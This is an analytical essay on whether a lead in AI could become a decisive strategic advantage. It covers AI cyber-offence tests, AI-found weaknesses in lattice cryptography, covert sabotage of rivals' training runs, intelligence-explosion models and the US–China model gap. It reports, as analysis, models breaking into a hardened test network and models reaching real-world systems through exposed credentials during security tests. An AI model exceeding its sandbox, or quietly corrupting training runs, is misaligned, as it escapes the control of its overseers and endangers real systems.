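Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people in cyber operations, and the results from 2026 fit that expectation. The most striking are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report on two OpenAI models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike the institute's earlier test networks, no deliberate weakness for models to find. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

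*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks. This behaviour is more relevant than speed alone to the contest of measure and countermeasure, because nobody had left the models a solution and they had to work out how to defeat the defences themselves.

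However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection but no active defenders, human or AI. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than intended, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. The network was much smaller than most real ones and had no real users. On the other hand, the institute thinks larger budgets or a human guiding the models could have produced even better results.

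In the formula's terms, the attacker's n in this test was less than a day, but the test gives no value for c because nobody was trying to stop the attack. Active defenders can make a large difference, though they don't always. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, carried out on two organisations. CISA's team got into both. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

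Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. In tests of evasion, which matters most when a target is being monitored, it succeeded 52 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings may be consistent with the institute's, since "hardened" can mean many things.

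GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, yet it averaged 85 percent success in Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Modest differences can add up in a long operation, since an attacker with an 85 percent chance of success at each of 20 steps would complete all 20 only about 4 percent of the time. This gives some support to the view that a small lead in AI could be decisive. But a country slightly behind would mainly need its AI to defend networks, and the institute did not test whether the older model could have kept the newer ones out.

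### Breaking codes and confirming them

Lattice cryptography, one of the main ways to protect data against future quantum computers, hides secrets in mathematical grids with hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results about it found by unreleased Claude models. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the results only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards and that current data remained safe.

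The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make them efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. This grows so slowly that enlarging the components would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in actual use, however, the new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with about 300 digits. The panel expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether it will ever threaten practical systems.

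The same research helped defenders. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack on either kind of lattice using ordinary computers. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, which the panel regards as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The panel recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that owners can replace a scheme quickly.

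Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no production system yet used. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic warned HAWK's designers in June, and the scheme was withdrawn 17 hours after the public announcement. A government that found the same weakness could have said nothing and waited for its rivals to adopt the scheme.

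AI is well suited to work on codes and computer networks partly because success is easy to check. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, estimate that a team of about six mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea for breaking a code. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars, so a country with enough chips could afford to try them even if nearly all failed. But there is no comparably easy way to check whether a plan for winning a war would work.

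### Attacker, defender or first finder

A newly discovered software flaw is most useful to whoever finds it first, but the finder must choose between repairing it and exploiting it. The United States and China run much of the same software, so if the leader reports a flaw to the manufacturer, the repair also protects its rival. If the leader keeps the flaw secret, its own hospitals and power companies remain exposed, and the rival's AI may find the flaw next. The leader could quietly repair its military systems, but hardly its whole economy. Two of AGI's supposed advantages, repairing the leader's own weaknesses and exploiting its rival's, therefore often conflict.

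Keeping an attack secret is more attractive when it breaks encryption. A state can record a rival's encrypted messages today and read them once it finds an attack, so replacing a broken scheme protects only later messages.

AI's effect on the security of ordinary software has been mixed so far. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. If AI finds flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers could eventually run short of them. But Horne also warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks, because AI can exploit long-neglected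 flaws on a much larger scale.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for the time being. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that attacks suit automation because an attacker knows at once whether one has worked. A defender has no such clear sign of success and has to work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. Under the formula, an attacker who needs two days to find each new way in stays ahead of a defender who needs thirty days to close it, for as long as there are new ways in to find.

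The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none exploited new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The victims could have prevented many of the attacks with ordinary good practice. The attackers often used cheap open models, so they did not need a lead in AI. A state with a secret, much better model might also find new weaknesses, but it would probably save them for important targets, and outsiders might not notice.

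### Obstructing the rival's AI

The leader could also slow its rival's responses by interfering with the AI that devises them. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss covert operations to degrade training runs, cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres. If sabotage delayed each of the rival's countermeasures by three months, c in the formula would rise from 6 to 9 and the leader would be ahead 75 percent of the time, a much larger gain than it got from halving a two-month design stage.

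The rival can use sabotage too, and Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of mutual assured AI malfunction depends on that. If each side delayed the other by three months, the leader's share would be 9/15, or 60 percent, so an equal exchange would still help the leader a little. But a rival would probably do better to damage the leader's AI project before it matured than to delay one weapon after another.

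The best-known precedent for sabotaging a technology programme by computer is Stuxnet, a worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2009. It destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Weisiger says that an AGI would have no reliable way past such an air gap. Stuxnet got past one, but a single success does not show that the method is reliable. The damage was temporary because Iran replaced the centrifuges and later enriched far more uranium. An AI developer could also recover quickly from deleted files if it kept copies of its model weights offline. Subtle, unnoticed changes to a training run would do more lasting harm.

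A government that used an AI to sabotage a rival's laboratory would also have to worry that it might attack other targets. Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Karl Mueller adds, in his chapter in the Perry World House collection, that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A state that discovered sabotage might conclude that its rival was about to disarm it, and strike first.

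### Weapons that cannot change quickly

Countering a drone or a submarine usually takes new equipment, and AI can speed up only part of the work of producing it. In Weisiger's account of modern battle, any technology that gives one side an important advantage becomes an obvious target, and firepower is so heavy that no system survives for long. An army with AGI would need constant replacements, so the rate of resupply would limit what it could do. Defenders could also use AI to make well-supplied positions even harder to attack.

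The war in Ukraine is good evidence that innovations lead to countermeasures when both sides have similar technology. It is weaker evidence about a war in which one side can invent much faster than the other, since neither Russia nor Ukraine has had that advantage. Weisiger's point about resupply holds whether or not one side has it.

Defenders also rely on equipment that takes years to build or modify, which worries Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. If AI found a way to defeat such a system, engineers might not be able to modify it in time. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate,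 including some that the United States developed but never deployed, because they do not share the weaknesses of the present forces. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

The leader would have this problem too, despite its better AI. For years it would still depend on submarines, aircraft and satellites built before AGI, and a rival with somewhat weaker AI could search them for weaknesses.

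## Self-improvement: whether a lead in AI lengthens itself

Many people who expect a lasting lead in AI think the lead would grow, because the leading country could use its AI for AI research. If it did grow, a rival country could do less and less to counter the leader. This would require AI to speed up its own improvement, and the leader to gain more from this than a rival that reaches the same point a little later. There is much better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

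### How the loop works

1. A company's AI becomes good enough to do AI research: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
2. The company runs many copies of it.
3. The copies find better training methods, model designs, data and tools.
4. With this better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
5. Those researchers carry out the next round of improvements.

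If each round of self-improvement is faster than the last, the result is a software intelligence explosion. It needs no new chips, so the time it takes to build factories would not delay it. Rendall and colleagues also describe loops in which AI improves the design and production of chips, or attracts more investment, but these depend on building physical things.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the pace of AI progress would jump as soon as AI could do all of AI research and development, because companies could then run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today. Whether progress would keep accelerating after that depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

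### When progress speeds up and when it slows

Software efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work a given set of chips can do. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

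Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the AI can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, so the time it takes, relative to the last one, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling is quicker than the one before if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes three months, all ten take just over six years at r = 0.8, 30 months at r = 1, 19 months at r = 1.2, and 10 months at r = 2.

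The formula can't hold forever, because at r = 1.2 it implies infinitely many doublings in the first 27 and a half months. There must be some limit to how much software can improve on given chips, and r has to fall as software approaches that limit.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They conclude that software has probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, take r to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They assume that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that r would then decline as software neared its limit. On these assumptions, they think there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of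 AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. They say that much of this is guesswork.

The range for r is wide because the evidence varies by field. Ege Erdil and other researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Rendall and colleagues list among the strongest critiques, that ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks would stop growth from feeding on itself. Automation would still matter if r were below 1. If it made progress eight times faster at first, the pace could decline for quite a while and still be well above the old one.

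### Experiments need compute

Researchers need chips to test their ideas for improving AI, and a million AIs doing research on the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion, and it also makes past estimates of r hard to interpret. AI companies were acquiring chips while they were hiring people, so some of the progress attributed to people in those estimates may have come from the chips.

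*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which is about 2.6 doublings. Suppose, for round numbers, that in one year cumulative human research doubled once and cumulative computing for experiments doubled twice. If only human research counts as an input, r is 2.6, far above the threshold.

But if labour and computing matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing, then research effort doubled 1.5 times, and each doubling brought 1.7 doublings of efficiency. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, only labour grows. Each doubling of labour then brings just 0.86 doublings of efficiency, so progress slows down. The same historical data can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how computing is counted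 in research effort.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many experiments, both halves of the research effort would grow, and the figure in the example would return to 1.7. That assumption is probably too optimistic, because although researchers can test many ideas on small models, some ideas can be judged only at the scale of the largest ones, which still takes a lot of compute. But with the numbers above, progress keeps accelerating even if each doubling of software efficiency lets the chips run only about 12 percent more experiments. AI researchers might also pick better experiments, make fewer mistakes in setting them up, and stop hopeless ones sooner.

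This reply is weaker if labour cannot replace computing beyond some point. The square-root formula assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a missing experiment. If some facts about large models can be learned only by training large models, cleverer researchers will reach the limit sooner and then have to wait for those training runs.

Training time is a related obstacle. A company that needs three months to train each new model can produce only four generations a year. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time, but it then gives up the better model that a full run could have produced. Some improvements, such as better tools for the model to work with, need no retraining. Eth and Davidson expect both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to prevent an explosion.

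### How much AI already contributes

Until recently the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research came mostly from asking the researchers. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

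According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on an internal index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

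METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

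Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it because, the company said, the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR was completely free to share its broad conclusions and took no payment, so its estimate deserves more weight than a company's own figure, though it covers only one company over one year.

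Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast for the pace of overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so Cotra's rough guess for the increase needed today is ten times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

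Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Given METR's warnings about such reports, this is only mild support. It is also far above the 1.6-fold gain in the forum post. The post measured a narrower activity, and the models have improved much since, but the difference is large enough that at least one of the figures may be wrong.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which is a reason to lower Cotra's figure somewhat. If software accounted for 80 percent of the old progress, for example, software progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast to double the total rate, and labour would have to increase about fivefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.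 Kaplan's claim favours the software loop, because it means that better software can produce large gains. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which agrees with those who stress experiments.

A fivefold or tenfold gain in labour that only doubles progress is roughly what one would expect if experiments were already holding researchers back. The doubling also shows that experiments do not yet hold them back completely. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

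None of this measures r. While AI is taking over more of the tasks in AI research, progress should speed up even if r is below 1, because total labour is growing so fast. The value of r matters most once AI does nearly all the tasks and further growth in labour has to come from better software.

### What forecasters make of it

The METR estimate surprised people who had made detailed forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes it to mean that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it did historically. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expects AI to surpass whole teams of the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The group gets similar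 dates, from 2027 to mid-2028, by extrapolating several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share regularly, which would make such forecasts easier to check.

The surprise is evidence for faster progress, but it also shows that the group's model was wrong about something important that the group has not yet identified. I am therefore wary of the precise dates.

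The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons include METR's findings and AI's rapid progress in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

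AI research resembles mathematics in that results can be checked, since a new training method either produces a better score or does not. But a computer can check many proofs in minutes, whereas testing a training method may take weeks on thousands of chips, and predicting which line of research will prove useful in a year is harder still. The comparison is therefore most convincing for small, cheap experiments.

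Ege Erdil is more doubtful. He debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel introduces. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, a decade after Patel expects AI to match experts everywhere. Both debaters agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart and that even the lower one was high enough to justify serious planning.

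### A faster race and a longer lead

Even if Patel is right about the pace, the leader would not necessarily pull away. Suppose a leader six months ahead of its rival automates AI research and then progresses at four times the old pace. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as would once have taken two years. The rival, still at the old pace, only reaches the point at which the leader automated. The gap has grown from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to two years' worth.

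Then the rival automates its own research. The table shows the gap, in years of old-pace progress, under different assumptions about what happens next.

| After the rival automates | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both progress at four times the old pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each one's pace doubles every six months after it automates | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Each one's pace falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1 in successive half-years | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
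| Both progress at four times the old pace, up to a ceiling of six years' progress | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The leader holds the rival to twice the old pace | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If both follow the same path, the rival always has what the leader had six months earlier. This holds whether the pace keeps doubling and the gap in capability grows to sixteen years' worth of progress, or the pace falls and the gap nearly closes. If software reaches a ceiling, the rival catches up six months after the leader gets there, and any remaining advantage has to come from chips or from what the leader did in the meantime. The lead in time grows only if the leader holds the rival back. In that case, the rival at month 24 is where the leader was at month 9, so the lead has grown from six months to fifteen.

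Self-improvement can therefore make a lead much larger without making it last longer. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival six months behind in algorithms needs about 2.4 times as much computing to train an equally capable model. If those six months came to contain two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the rival would need 36 times as much. The six-month lead would also grow from one to four of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbered levels, if each level counts as half a year of progress at the old pace. If the pace kept doubling, as in the second row of the table, the gap would reach 16 levels by month 18, about the gap at which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination might be possible. The leader would still have to use its lead before the rival's AI became good enough to protect the rival, which might happen well before the rival caught up.

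The pace of progress at Anthropic had already roughly doubled by October 2026. If the same were true of the leading American companies generally, the two or three months by which Chinese models trail would equal four to six months of progress at the old pace. The true gap could be larger, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Mowshowitz notes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress has not sped up apart from one jump.

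### Whether the rival would follow the same path

A shortage of chips is the most likely reason a rival would improve more slowly. By Segal's figures, China has about a fifth of America's AI computing performance. In the simple model, a company with a fifth of the leader's chips can run a fifth as many AI researchers and a fifth as many experiments, so each improvement takes five times as long. The lead would then lengthen even if the leader did nothing to obstruct its rival. This is a better argument for divergence than self-improvement alone, though how long the chip gap would last depends on manufacturing and export controls.

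But the rival could avoid repeating some of the leader's research, including the failed experiments, by learning from publications, released models, or people who change jobs. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in a hundred days at typical efficiency. A large Chinese company could probably manage a training run of that size. Its shortage of chips would slow its discovery of new training methods, but it could still use methods it learned from others.

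The leader can make such learning harder by publishing less and keeping its best models for internal use. Anthropic's redactions in the METR report are a small example. Until now, Anthropic's customers, including other AI developers, have been able to use its released models for their own research, so each release has also helped competitors. A company that kept its best models for AI research to itself would widen the gap but give up the revenue from selling access to them.

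The leader might also choose to slow down. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies limit how capable their models become until they are better at understanding and monitoring them. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. In the example above, the leader would lose its whole lead if it paused for six months just before automating its research and the rival carried on. The rival would also catch up if the leader paused for six months a year after automating, while the rival continued at four times the old pace.

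## Speed: whether rivals can imitate in time

Faster progress can widen the gap in capability between two countries without lengthening the leader's lead in calendar time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind.

AI has been accelerating in this way. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A follower six months behind would trail by 3 points at the slower pace and by 7 at the faster one.

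### What a year's lead might be worth

Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead could decide a war if progress were fast enough. His example in Situational Awareness is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world but military technology 20 to 30 years behind the coalition's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because superintelligence might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

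If technology advanced at ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the 20-to-30-year technological lead seen in the Gulf War. To match that, a one-year lead would require 20 to 30 times the old pace, and a three-month lead, roughly what American companies have now, would require 80 to 120 times. For leads of only months, Aschenbrenner argues instead that a very fast intelligence explosion could take the leader from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI in that time. That AI might then disable the rival's forces by hacking, before anyone had built a new generation of weapons.

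The Gulf War is good evidence that superior technology can destroy a large conventional army. But the coalition used weapons it had already built and trained with. It spent months moving them to the Gulf and more than five weeks bombing Iraq before the ground attack. Iraq was also far poorer than its opponents and had no nuclear weapons. A country a year ahead in superintelligence starts with only better designs and still has to turn them into equipment.

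### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage. He started from a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that during the industrial era, a great power with technology thirty years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and fighter pilots could have shot down planes thirty years older until they ran out of ammunition. A lead of three years should therefore be enough if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

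No country had a thirty-year lead in the industrial era, because inventions leaked out of whole economies over decades. Kokotajlo expected a single AI project to keep its secrets better than a whole economy could. It could read what others published and keep its own discoveries private. Making research 10 to 100 times more effective would not do the same for spying, and investors could support the project for years while it sold nothing. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even if progress was gradual.

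Christiano replied that a project which refuses to sell its technology gives up the revenue it needs to buy chips and other people's technology. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, investors who were rich a year ago may now be too poor, relative to everyone else, to keep such a project in the lead. But a company can sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and a government can fund a secret project through taxes. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. His objection is therefore much weaker against states than against companies.

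Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. He had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If public research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs about five weeks to gain 100. To stay a year ahead, the leader now has to keep 1,000 ideas to itself. Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a lead would probably survive a few years of fast progress, though he still thought a lead of months could be decisive if it survived.

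Even with this correction, the number of unshared ideas may matter more in a war than the time a rival would need to find them. By that measure, the leader in the example is as strong as before. If every project kept all its ideas private, the lead in time would stay the same while the gap in ideas widened, as with the two cars. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much AI research is public.

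### How long AI leads have lasted

Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from about two months to ten, mainly because people measure it differently. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. From January to May 2026 the average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely cover the same models.

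Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. He measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the earlier day when a closed model on the market first scored as well. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does much the same with the company's Intelligence Index. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks, whose questions developers can see, from private ones.

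Others have measured only hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports American and British government institutes' tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the overall scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber tasks.

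The table compares each model or group with the best American closed models.

| Date | Follower | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best Chinese model | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (American, open-weight) | Progress Index | 71 days | Raschka |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (Chinese, open-weight) | Intelligence Index | 9.8 months | yaroslavvb |
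| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (Chinese, open-weight) | Progress Index | 130 days | Raschka |
| January 2023 to October 2025, average | Best open-weight model | Epoch Capabilities Index | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026, average | Best open-weight model | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
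| Spring 2026 | Open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese, open-weight) | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | Government hacking tests | 32.2 percent against 76.2 percent | Shen |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight) | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
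| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | Progress Index | 64 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

The gap is smallest on the day the follower releases its model. It then grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better one, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 within a month. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If the next advance takes as long, the gap will reach 164 days and will have averaged 114 days, or nearly four months. The Cipher Brief's estimate of two to three months for the present gap is therefore at the low end.

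Closed models also improve in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting from the weaker model overstates the gap and counting from the stronger one understates it, and so prefers to fit a smooth line through each side's scores.

The gap has no clear trend. It fell from nearly ten months to about three on the Intelligence Index between December 2024 and mid-2026. The average gap rose slightly on Epoch AI's index, and *How far behind are open models?* found the smallest gap around January 2025, when R1 came out. But the followers haven't been as much as a year behind on any of the general measures since then. Meanwhile the leaders sped up, with the best score on Epoch AI's index growing almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before. The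 followers must have sped up too, or they would have fallen much further behind.

### The "durable lead" assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses figures like these to criticise governments that weaken safety rules to win the AI race. Such a policy makes sense only if a burst of speed can create a lasting gap, which Abiri calls the "durable lead" assumption. People who make this assumption point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers would have switching to another company's AI.

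Abiri replies that Chinese models nearly caught up despite all this. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Over roughly the same period, the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3.

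These figures overstate how far China had caught up. Scores on an old test bunch together as models approach full marks, even if one model is much better at harder work. The Arena comparison also ends a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, when the gap was unusually small. Around the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

Abiri's broader point, that followers need months rather than decades to catch up, is well supported, and Aschenbrenner does not deny it. They disagree about what a lead of months would be worth. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety rules might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

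### What the benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI and Raschka both point out that companies do not always release their best models, so public scores may understate the American lead. Developers can also tune their models for public tests, which may partly explain why open-weight models trail by four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones.

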